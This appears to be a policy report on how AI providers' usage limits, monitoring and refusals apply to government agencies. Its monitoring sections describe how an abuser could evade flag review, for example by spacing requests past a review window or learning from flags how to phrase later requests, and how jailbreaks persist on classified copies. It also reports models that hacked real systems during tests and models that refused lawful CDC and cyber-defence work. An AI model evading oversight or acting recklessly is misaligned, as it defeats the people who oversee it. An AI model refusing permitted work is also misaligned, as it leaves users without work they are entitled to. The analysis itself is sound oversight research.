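The exception for weapons forbids using the system to "independently" direct them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. Similarly, the ban on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval under law, regulation, or Department policy.

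OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This technical limit seems a stronger barrier than the weapons clause, though it wouldn't stop an officer from asking a cloud model to rank targets for a weapon that somebody else fires.

On surveillance, the February text bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Almost any government programme has some constraint, such as a stated purpose or a limit on data retention, so a programme that monitored millions of Americans under a weak rule would not be "unconstrained". The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" ties the ban to existing law, so it is hard to name a lawful form of monitoring that the ban prohibits. "Private information" may also exclude public posts and records that data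 brokers sell openly.

On March 2, OpenAI and the department added two paragraphs that close part of the gap. The first bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second extends this to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The second paragraph restricts more than a lawful-use clause alone would, because US law leaves agencies considerable room to buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

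"Intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance that the department can describe as a by-product. Suppose a military unit buys location records for 50,000 phones near a naval base and asks the model to find three suspected foreign agents. The records include thousands of Americans, but the unit can argue that it isn't intentionally surveilling them because it isn't looking for them. If the model then finds that one agent met an American engineer four times, and an analyst asks for the engineer's movements over the past month, that is deliberate tracking, which the March wording seems to forbid. The department might reply that this is counterintelligence, not "domestic surveillance", or that the opening words of the first paragraph, "consistent with applicable laws", preserve whatever the law permits. OpenAI could reject both readings only if it learned of the request.

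The protection also covers only "U.S. persons and nationals". Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the contract cites, US persons are mainly citizens and permanent residents. A student on a visa or an asylum seeker would probably not be covered.

A separate sentence in the contract bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The 1878 act generally stops the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The sentence adds little to the act and doesn't govern police departments or immigration agencies, which aren't parties to the contract.

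### Does naming today's laws freeze them?

OpenAI argues that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so the department would have to meet the current standards even if the government later weakened them. The published wording supports this for at most one document, Directive 3000.09, which it cites with its date, January 25, 2023. A court could reasonably read that as a reference to the 2023 edition, but the date is in the sentence that requires testing before deployment. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, which more naturally means whatever policy applies when the department uses the system.

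The surveillance laws have years in their names, but a name like the National Security Act of 1947 normally refers to the act as amended, and Congress has amended both that act and the 1978 surveillance act many times. The contract also cites an executive order, which a president can rewrite, and "applicable" departmental directives, without dates. Unless an unpublished clause fixes all of these at their 2026 versions, OpenAI's claim is much stronger than the text it published.

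This question soon became a practical one, because NSPM-11 ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. If a new edition relaxes the testing rules, OpenAI can cite the 2023 date to argue that the old rules still apply. The department can argue that any looser rules on human control do take effect, because the sentence covering them is undated. The two sides could also amend the contract.

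OpenAI says it has kept other protections. It runs the safety checks, including classifiers that it can update, has staff with security clearances "in the loop", and can terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms. NSPM-11 could weaken at least two of these. A stricter classifier might count as a material change that needs the government's approval, and a right to terminate is weaker if the contract must also ensure that OpenAI can't stop the system from working. OpenAI's published account predates the memorandum by three months and doesn't address the conflict.

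### The disputed "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers for the four companies that won awards in July 2025. The government redacted many of them heavily. An updated OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, contains a refusal exemption. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national-security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

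OpenAI and the department both deny that OpenAI agreed to the phrase. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, described the document as an earlier draft from the department. He said OpenAI rejected the phrase and the department removed it before the two sides signed.

Several facts are hard to reconcile with that account. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said that the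 document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date.

The department's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. A department spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". If an earlier signed version had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it, the spokesman's statement would still be true, but OpenAI's statement that it "never agreed" to such language would be false. The February 27 amendment has the same heading for mission models, but the government redacted all the text below it.

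The papers show that the department wanted models that rarely refuse, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply them. It is also unclear how dangerous such a model would be. Khlaaf reads "minimal refusal" as probably meaning little or no safeguards, but a model could have kept most of its safety training and just stopped refusing to summarise reports about bomb damage. Resolving this would require the missing definition of which requests the model should accept.

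The same amendment contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. That section might cover whether OpenAI can inspect what the military does, who receives alerts, and what happens after a violation. OpenAI says it can verify compliance independently, which the redacted text could confirm or contradict.

The released papers for Google and xAI have no oversight section. The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts when it published, so the two companies may still have agreed to some oversight. It had mostly the 2025 prototype agreements, under which all four companies would exchange information with the department and advise it on risks. Google, for example, would run seminars on "responsible AI".

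For xAI, the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* adds only that the department planned to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. A company can also satisfy a government by relaxing a rule for everybody, so that the military no longer needs an exemption from it. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for surveillance or for technology mainly meant to injure people, and OpenAI had removed its general ban on "military and warfare" in 2024.

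### Civilian agencies got a different clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, at first followed the military's approach. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for all contracts for AI capabilities. The law firm Baker Botts explained in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft also barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies. It would have given every civilian buyer both a use exemption and a refusal exemption.

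The June draft removed both provisions and limited the licence to each contract's purposes and scope, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's note *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause took effect on October 19. It overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor's ban on tracking people, for example, should still apply unless it conflicts with the clause, though agencies and vendors could disagree about what counts as a conflict.

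The final clause protects some safeguards by requiring vendors to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A benefits office buying under these terms therefore learns when its model becomes more permissive. The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time. The military's January strategy, by contrast, treats usage restrictions mainly as obstacles.

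### Police and immigration agencies

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned "any law enforcement application", except that US agencies could use Claude for back-office work, and for finding missing persons and other analysis that didn't impair anyone's rights. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) extended a limited set of uses, such as call-centre support and summarising documents, to police in more countries. It also banned inferring people's race or religion from biometric data, and systems that detect emotions in settings such as interrogations.

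In 2023 the policy forbade any police task that it did not list as allowed. It now lists what the police may not do, ending with a general ban on law-enforcement uses that impair civil liberties or human rights, so an unlisted task is allowed unless it harms someone's rights. Anthropic reworded the section in 2025 and said that this did not change what it permitted. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise describes most of the latest changes, in force since November 12, as clarifications, based partly on misuse for surveillance that the company had observed.

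The current policy is strict on surveillance. It bans predictive policing, tracking individuals, facial recognition, biometric systems that sort people by race, politics or religion, and work on tools that others will use for prohibited surveillance. The ban on tracking covers the analysis of data that an agency already holds. The policy also binds the end users of products built on Claude, so it applies to police who buy such a product from a contractor.

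Two passages are harder to apply. The policy allows emotion recognition for "medical or safety reasons", and a police force might argue that spotting an agitated suspect is a matter of safety. The list also no longer explicitly permits searching for missing persons, as it did in the 2023 and 2024 policies. A kidnapped child can't consent to being located, so the tracking ban, read literally, might prohibit work that Anthropic once explicitly allowed. A tailored contract could fix this, but a small police department may not have the bargaining power or the lawyers to get one.

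Under Anthropic's rules, an immigration agency could use Claude to help judge whether someone may stay in the country, but not to decide whether to detain them in the meantime. Anthropic treats decisions on immigration, asylum and citizenship status as "high-risk" but allowed. An asylum officer may use Claude's recommendation if a qualified person with the authority to change it reviews it and the applicant learns that AI was involved. Detention decisions fall under Anthropic's outright ban on using Claude for law-enforcement decisions.

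These rules have cost Anthropic business. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* reports that the company turned down requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies. The restrictions affected the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. An administration official complained that the policy makes a moral judgment about how police do their work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. Both articles rely on the same Semafor report and don't describe the tasks Anthropic refused, so it is unclear whether they involved mass surveillance or something closer to an ordinary investigation. The official has a point in either case, because the policy contains no exception for tracking that a judge has approved.

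OpenAI's policy at that time banned the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Gizmodo observed that this may not rule out monitoring that the law permits. The word "unauthorized" could therefore give a police department roughly the same latitude that an "all lawful uses" clause gives the army, without any special contract. OpenAI now requires prior approval for law-enforcement uses, which returns the decision to the company.

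### What became of the limits on facial recognition

Amazon and Microsoft had already tried to restrict police use of facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Amazon announced that it would pause police use of the facial-recognition features in Rekognition, its image-analysis service, for one year, and hoped Congress would pass rules in that time. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

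Congress passed no such law that year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice. In early 2024 the Justice Department disclosed in an inventory that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find images containing nudity, weapons or explosives. Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation of the pause, since Rekognition has many features that don't compare faces. That was a fair reading of its promise, but most people in 2020 probably thought the pause was broader.

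In May 2024 Microsoft extended its restriction to newer models by changing the rules for its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The new rules barred facial recognition by or for US police departments. They also barred police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings. Police could still use the service for other work, and the first ban didn't apply to departments outside the United States.

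### Terms for other governments

Providers have published even less about their contracts with other governments. Britain's technology department signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025, but these were voluntary statements of intent rather than contracts for a particular agency.

In the best-known enforcement case, Microsoft cut off some cloud-storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025. The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets had reported in August that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, used Microsoft's cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the review it opened after the report found evidence supporting parts of it. Microsoft based its findings on its own business records and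 said it had not looked at the customer's content.

Journalists had supplied the facts in this case, so Microsoft's power to suspend services mattered more than any monitoring. The suspension did limited damage to the company's relationship with Israel, since it kept providing other services there, including cybersecurity. Under NSPM-11, American national-security agencies are supposed to make sure no supplier could suspend their services in the same way.

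## Can a provider monitor a government system it cannot see into?

Microsoft learned from journalists what Unit 8200 was keeping in Microsoft's own cloud. A provider whose model runs on a government's computers will often know even less. How much it can see depends on who runs those computers and whether the provider still operates any part of the system after delivering the model. If it doesn't, it can't monitor the system and has to trust the agency to follow the limits in the contract.

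### Four places to run a model

Agencies ordinarily send their prompts to the provider's cloud, where the provider's classifiers score them and the provider keeps the logs. Few city police departments have a classified network, so most would work this way, either directly or through a cloud company such as Amazon. If the provider doesn't monitor such a department, it is because the two agreed to an exemption, not because monitoring is technically impossible.

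In a government cloud, the agency or its contractor controls the servers, but provider staff with security clearances may still run some of the software. OpenAI's description of its classified work for the Department of War fits this arrangement best.

On an isolated classified network, meaning one cut off from the provider, the provider hands over a finished model and the government or a contractor runs everything from then on. The military got its Claude Gov models through partner companies' platforms, and cloud companies helped test them, but Anthropic couldn't see into the systems running them.

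A model can also run on a local device, such as a laptop in a patrol car or a computer on a drone. The device then holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the device's owner can keep using the model without contacting anyone.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | Who can read them | Who can update classifiers | Who can suspend use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own cloud | The provider, by default | Approved provider staff, usually after a flag | The provider | The provider |
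| Government cloud with cleared provider staff | Undisclosed in OpenAI's case | Undisclosed; OpenAI says cleared staff are "in the loop" | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI says it can end the contract; whether it can switch off the model is undisclosed |
| Isolated classified network | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor, if anyone | The government; the provider can only stop supplying new models |
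| Local device | The device's owner, if it keeps any | The device's owner | The device's owner | The device's owner |

Governments also use their own platforms for unclassified work. The Department of War has one called GenAI.mil, which 3 million civilian and military staff use, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the department approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work in August after months of security testing. Much of what staff type into such a system is presumably no more secret than a bank's correspondence, so secrecy alone would be a weak reason to keep the provider from monitoring it.

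### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

The best public evidence about a classified deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk. The Department of War justified the designation partly by the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. To rebut this, Anthropic had to show that it had no control over the deployed model, which meant admitting that it couldn't enforce its own rules there.

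The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score and records it. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't stop an answer or change what the model does, whereas safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can sometimes intervene. Anthropic also can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it.

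This left the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". The military version was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Suppose an officer asks Claude Gov to work out the movements of 200 American protesters from a database of phone locations. The monitor might give the prompt a very high score. If the model's training doesn't lead it to refuse, it answers, and the score goes into a record that nobody at Anthropic can open. It is not publicly known whether anyone in the department reads those scores.

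Much of the technical detail comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and the company had an obvious interest in appearing powerless. But the department controls the networks and had every reason to contradict Ramasamy. Instead it backed away from its claim about back doors. For a classified system, outsiders are unlikely to get better evidence than that. (The legal fight went on: an appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a parallel designation in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.)

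Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, says the company can influence a model only before deployment, by negotiating terms, training the model to refuse certain things, and deciding whether to deliver it. A deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. The department and the cloud companies then test the new model on prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise those tests, and the department decides when to install the model.

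When somebody discovers a new jailbreak, Anthropic can adjust a classifier on its own cloud as soon as it has a fix. The copy of the model on the classified network stays vulnerable until the department accepts a new model or builds its own defence, and Anthropic can't tell whether anyone there has tried the jailbreak.

With no logs, the company has to rely on what people happen to tell it. In one example from the court record, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies the department with software. The record doesn't show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's competence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the department that the company had no objection, but Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, still cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic. After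 seeing this, a supplier may ask fewer questions.

### What OpenAI has and hasn't shown

OpenAI describes a deployment in which it keeps much more control. Besides running its own classifiers, it says it has full discretion over its "safety stack", the set of checks around the model. The model stays in the cloud, so requests should pass through those checks. The cleared staff include engineers who help the government use the system and safety researchers who are "in the loop".

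The account is technically plausible. If it is accurate, OpenAI can add a stricter classifier to a classified network without training a new model, and someone outside the military chain of command might see a warning. OpenAI's contract wording, despite its gaps, would then be easier to enforce than Anthropic's firmer bans.

The public evidence that OpenAI monitors its classified deployment is thin, and consists mainly of the company's own statement and the contract extracts it chose to publish. The papers that The Intercept obtained include a contract for the deployment, but the government redacted all the text in the contract's section on testing and refining OpenAI's models. OpenAI hasn't published a count of flags, an example of a flag and what happened to it, or a description of what the cleared researchers can read. "In the loop" could mean that they see every suspicious prompt, that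 they see only monthly totals, or that they are called in only when the software breaks.

Even if the researchers see everything, secrecy also limits whom they can tell. A researcher who reads a classified prompt that clearly breaks the contract can't simply describe it to an executive who has no clearance, yet an executive would presumably decide whether to end the contract. OpenAI may have solved this by getting clearances for some senior managers, or by agreeing on wording that reveals nothing secret, but it hasn't said so.

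In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The remark deserves little weight as evidence because Amodei runs a competitor and wrote the memo within hours of the government's announcement that it would drop Anthropic. In a statement Anthropic published in March, he apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". A stronger objection to OpenAI's design comes from people who think the company has kept too much power. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief in support of the government, which it summarises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The institute argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. OpenAI's ability to update its classifiers creates this kind of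 risk, since a badly tuned update could unintentionally block a legitimate request from a field hospital.

That argument applies to changing or stopping the model, but not to reading the logs. A provider could receive warnings from a monitor that can't block anything, and the government could test each new classifier before installing it, as it already does with new versions of Claude. Claude Gov's monitor already can't interfere with the model, so the only change needed would be to send its scores to someone outside the department. The department couldn't object that this gave the provider a veto over battlefield decisions, but it might still refuse because even a bare score can reveal something about a secret operation.

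### Logs that the customer keeps

Providers keep logs because some misuse is visible only across several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a student, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

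Many customers don't want the provider to hold such a record. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to address this. The customer stores the record of its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts, and sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. The storage, the keys and the fully automated review are separate options, so an agency could presumably hold its own logs and still let Anthropic's reviewers examine flags.

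Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the review of alerts, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the window is. The window's length determines what an abuser could hide by spreading the work out. If it were 30 days, a police analyst could keep any two profiles from falling in the same window by leaving five weeks between them. Profiling the 40 protesters from the earlier example would then take almost four years, so even a short window would be a real obstacle.

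OpenAI's equivalent is called Private Safety Processing. The content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that signal, and the customer can choose to share the underlying text in order to appeal. OpenAI's rules for developers also allow it to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. OpenAI then keeps the content in encrypted logs in storage it manages.

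Both schemes work well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the organisation's leaders want to catch them. Large banks helped to design Anthropic's version, and it is sensible for a bank to focus on those threats, but the approach fails when the leaders themselves are the abusers.

Suppose the chief of police ordered the 40 profiles. Under Anthropic's scheme, the flag goes to the department's security team, which reports to the chief, and someone marks it as a false alarm. An audit log will show who opened the flag, but the department holds that log too, and in the fully automated version no Anthropic employee needs to look at anything. The flag may also help the chief by showing which requests the software detected, and therefore how to phrase the next ones to avoid detection.

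OpenAI's scheme does somewhat better, since the company would learn that its software had detected, for example, high-severity surveillance. If OpenAI asked about it, the department could reply that it was investigating a plot and decline to share the prompts. OpenAI would then have to choose between cutting off a police force based only on a label and taking the chief's word. Repeated warnings would give OpenAI a stronger case, provided the system has a category for this kind of abuse. If the department were also exempt from suspension, OpenAI could not act on the warnings.

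The weakness is who receives the alerts, which the designers could change without altering the rest of the system. The same software could also send each alert to an inspector or court official who doesn't answer to the chief and who holds a key to the logs. Neither company has announced such an option for governments.

### When the model itself misbehaves

An agency that rejects all outside monitoring also loses help detecting misbehavior by the model itself, which can happen even when the agency is honest. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One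 model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but hadn't tried to conceal what they did.

Other companies' models were involved in similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems. After its first three cases, Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

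Military cyber units and government red teams run exercises much like these. An isolated network should stop a model from reaching the internet, and it also makes a stolen password much less useful, because the thief would first have to get onto the network. But the people who ran the 2026 tests also believed their systems were closed off, and even a model confined to an isolated network may be able to reach another unit's database.

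The agency can look for this itself and has strong reason to. But it usually can't recognise that the fault lies in the model, because it sees one odd event in one exercise and may blame the configuration. A developer with records from many customers could notice that the same model had ignored the same kind of evidence elsewhere, and could retrain it. If the agency keeps its incident secret, every other customer goes on running a model with the same flaw.

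Testing before deployment helps, but it covers only the situations that the testers think of. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas described what would still worry the department even if there were no kill switch: "The model is unpredictable" (quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The remark was part of a discussion of why the government might distrust a supplier, but unpredictability is at least as good a reason for somebody to watch what the model does once it is running.

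Monitoring whether an agent strayed can also be the least intrusive kind, because the developer mostly needs to know which systems the agent touched, what permissions it used and whether it stopped when told to. For a police department, such a record could leave out the names of suspects and the text of witness statements. This would be harder to arrange for an offensive cyber unit, because a list of the systems its agent touched would reveal its targets.

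### What false alarms cost, and whether tuning can reduce them

Agencies also complain that monitoring flags too much lawful work, even where the provider can see everything. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the problem.

Suppose an agency sends 1,000,000 requests a month and 10 of them are abusive. A classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,990. Reviewers then face about 5,000 flags. At five minutes each, that takes about 417 hours, or roughly three people working full time. The share of flags that are real is

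real flags ÷ all flags = 9 ÷ (9 + 0.005 × 999,990) ≈ 0.18%,

which is about one in 557. The classifier isn't bad. Abuse is so rare in this example that even a small error rate on lawful requests swamps the real cases.

Now suppose it wrongly flags 5%. That would produce about 50,000 flags and 4,170 hours of review, enough work for 28 full-time staff, who would find one real case in roughly every 5,600 flags. An error rate that high is plausible when lawful work resembles crime. A fraud detective may paste in phishing emails all day, and a forensic chemist may ask how people make methamphetamine. Models can also refuse lawful requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners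 and the government to make the model suit the agency's mission, and there was no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

An agency facing 50,000 flags might reasonably ask for a monitoring exemption. The table compares that with two ways of tuning the system.

| Arrangement | Flags a month | Hours of review | Abusive requests found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly suited classifier, 5% false alarms | 50,009 | about 4,170 | 9 |
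| Classifier tuned to the agency's work, 0.5% false alarms | 5,009 | about 417 | 9 |
| Poorly suited classifier, then a second automated check that clears 95% of the false alarms and loses one real case | 2,508 | about 209 | 8 |
| Monitoring exemption | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these assumptions, tuning the classifier saves about 3,750 hours without reducing detection. Exempting the agency as well saves another 417 hours but misses all nine cases. Real tuning would probably miss a case or two, as the second check does here, but the figures would have to be very different for the exemption to look like the better way to save hours.

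The provider can tune its monitoring in several ways. It can give the classifier the contract's permitted uses, so that a question about methamphetamine from a forensic laboratory scores lower than the same question from a stranger. It can record a flag without blocking the answer, so that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of lawful requests doesn't stop a detective from getting those answers. It can also judge accounts instead of single requests. If all 10 abusive requests come from one analyst, catching any one of them may be enough. If misses were independent, a stricter threshold that caught each request only half the time would miss all 10 about once in 1,024 months. The true risk is higher, because an analyst who finds a wording that works will use it again. Even so, judging accounts lets the provider miss some individual requests in exchange for fewer false alarms.

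A stronger argument for exempting the agency than the hours spent on review is that each false alarm may lead an outsider to read part of a confidential file, including details about informants, victims and people the police will never charge. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that could happen 50,000 times a month to find nine abuses. Reviewers employed by the agency would avoid this disclosure, but they would be back under the chief of police's control. Probably the strongest reason to invest in automated checks is that they can reduce the number of files that any person opens.

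Tuning also requires someone to review the results. Anthropic can't tell whether Claude Gov's risk scores are accurate because it can't see which prompts scored high or whether they should have. A monitor that nobody outside the agency can check may be producing 50,000 false alarms a month or missing everything it should catch, and in either case the agency may conclude that monitoring doesn't work.

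An average rate can also hide where the false alarms come from. Suppose a forensic laboratory, a fraud squad and a few similar units send 50,000 of the million requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 90% of those but only 0.5% of the other 950,000. That makes 45,000 false flags from the specialists and 4,750 from everyone else, an overall rate of about 5%. The agency's leaders would see an unusable system and might ask for an exemption covering the whole force. Adjusting the classifier for the specialist units alone could remove up to nine-tenths of the flags, and the provider would still monitor the other 950,000 requests as before.

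## When do public agencies need capabilities that other users are refused?

Better tuning would help the fraud detectives, because the provider never meant to block them. It would do less for a virologist tracing an outbreak or an examiner analyzing ransomware. They may need help that the provider means to withhold from the public, and the provider can't safely give it without knowing who they are.

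### Work that resembles the crime

The overlap between legitimate and dangerous requests is easiest to see in disease control. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom. A public-health laboratory investigating a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases might ask a model which mutations would let the virus escape the current vaccine, because its staff have to decide whether to order a new one. Someone hoping to build a more dangerous virus could send the same question, and a classifier that sees only the text would give both the same score.

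Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a model with less biological ability. In August the company announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The change helps a doctor asking about lab results but not the laboratory in the example, because Anthropic still wanted virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. The company worries that skilled attackers can pass off dangerous work as ordinary research.

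Many people who defend computer networks were also meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In one example that OpenAI published, its GPT-5.6 Sol model refused a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. A thief could use the tool to log in as the victim, but a city's security team could use it to test whether the city's own laptops would block the attack. Similarly, before a benefits office takes its payment system offline to fix a flaw, it may want proof that the flaw is exploitable, which requires a working attack.

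In child-abuse cases, a detective may have 3,000 seized chat logs and want to know which ones show an adult grooming a child and what the abusers' slang means. A safety classifier may flag the logs because they contain abuse. But the detective only needs the model to read and sort such material, so the provider can allow that and still block the model from producing it.

An investigator looking for trafficking victims might link escort advertisements by phone number to work out where the same woman was sent each week. A violent ex-partner trying to find a woman might do much the same. The police force would need both a more compliant model and an exemption from Anthropic's general policy, which bans tracking people without their consent. Some intelligence agencies have a similar exemption that lets them use Claude to combat trafficking.

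Government scientists who test AI models also need safeguards disabled. In July 2026, British and American institutes compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with that of closed American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the institutes ran the American models with system-level safeguards disabled. Otherwise they would partly have measured how often the safeguards blocked the models.

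Public agencies can do much of their work without capabilities that other users are refused. For example, a town doesn't need an AI system that writes new exploits to update a mail server it hasn't patched in two years. Anthropic has committed up to $15 million in credits to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments find and fix flaws in their systems, and StateScoop reports that they can spend the credits on publicly available models.

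### The CDC's refusals

The best-documented case of these limits affecting a public agency is from 2025, when the commercial Claude model refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Claude Gov models existed by then, but they were for national-security customers, and the CDC is a civilian health agency.

Anthropic adapted the model to the agency's work, but this took time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes an email exchange between Anthropic and the Department of War, begun on December 4, 2025, in which Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved", so it lasted at least until then. A wait of a few weeks is tolerable in a quiet year but could do serious harm in the first month of an epidemic, so an agency like the CDC has good reason to arrange wider access in advance.

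Government lawyers later cited the refusals repeatedly in defending the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent. The incident is better evidence of a mismatch between the health agency's needs and the product it had bought, whose safeguards Anthropic had designed for the general public. According to the court, the fix changed what the model would do for the CDC. The agency could get that change whether or not anyone monitored its use.

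### How an agency gets vetted access

Since then, the main providers have set up standing programmes for this. For example, a state government's cybersecurity office might want to know whether an attacker could break into its unemployment-benefits system. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, an administrator applies once for the whole organisation, identifies it and describes the team's work. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. For this tier, the office mainly has to attest to basic account security, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days.

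The office needs the next tier, Red Team Access, to test the benefits system by breaking into it. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outbound network traffic. Every in-house team has to show that its testers are skilled. Companies must also document their wider security programme, for example with a certificate or an annual report, but Anthropic doesn't ask this of government teams. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

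Once the access is approved, the administrator assigns it to a particular workspace and adds only the people on the named team. Claude will then help them with penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and exploit development. Anthropic still prohibits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. The biology safeguards do not change, so this programme would not help a CDC virologist. By default, approval covers only the organisation's own systems. If the state office also tests county hospitals' systems, it probably needs a second approval.

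Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the office's prompts and answers stay on record, for 30 days by default on the Mythos models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If the office exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit.

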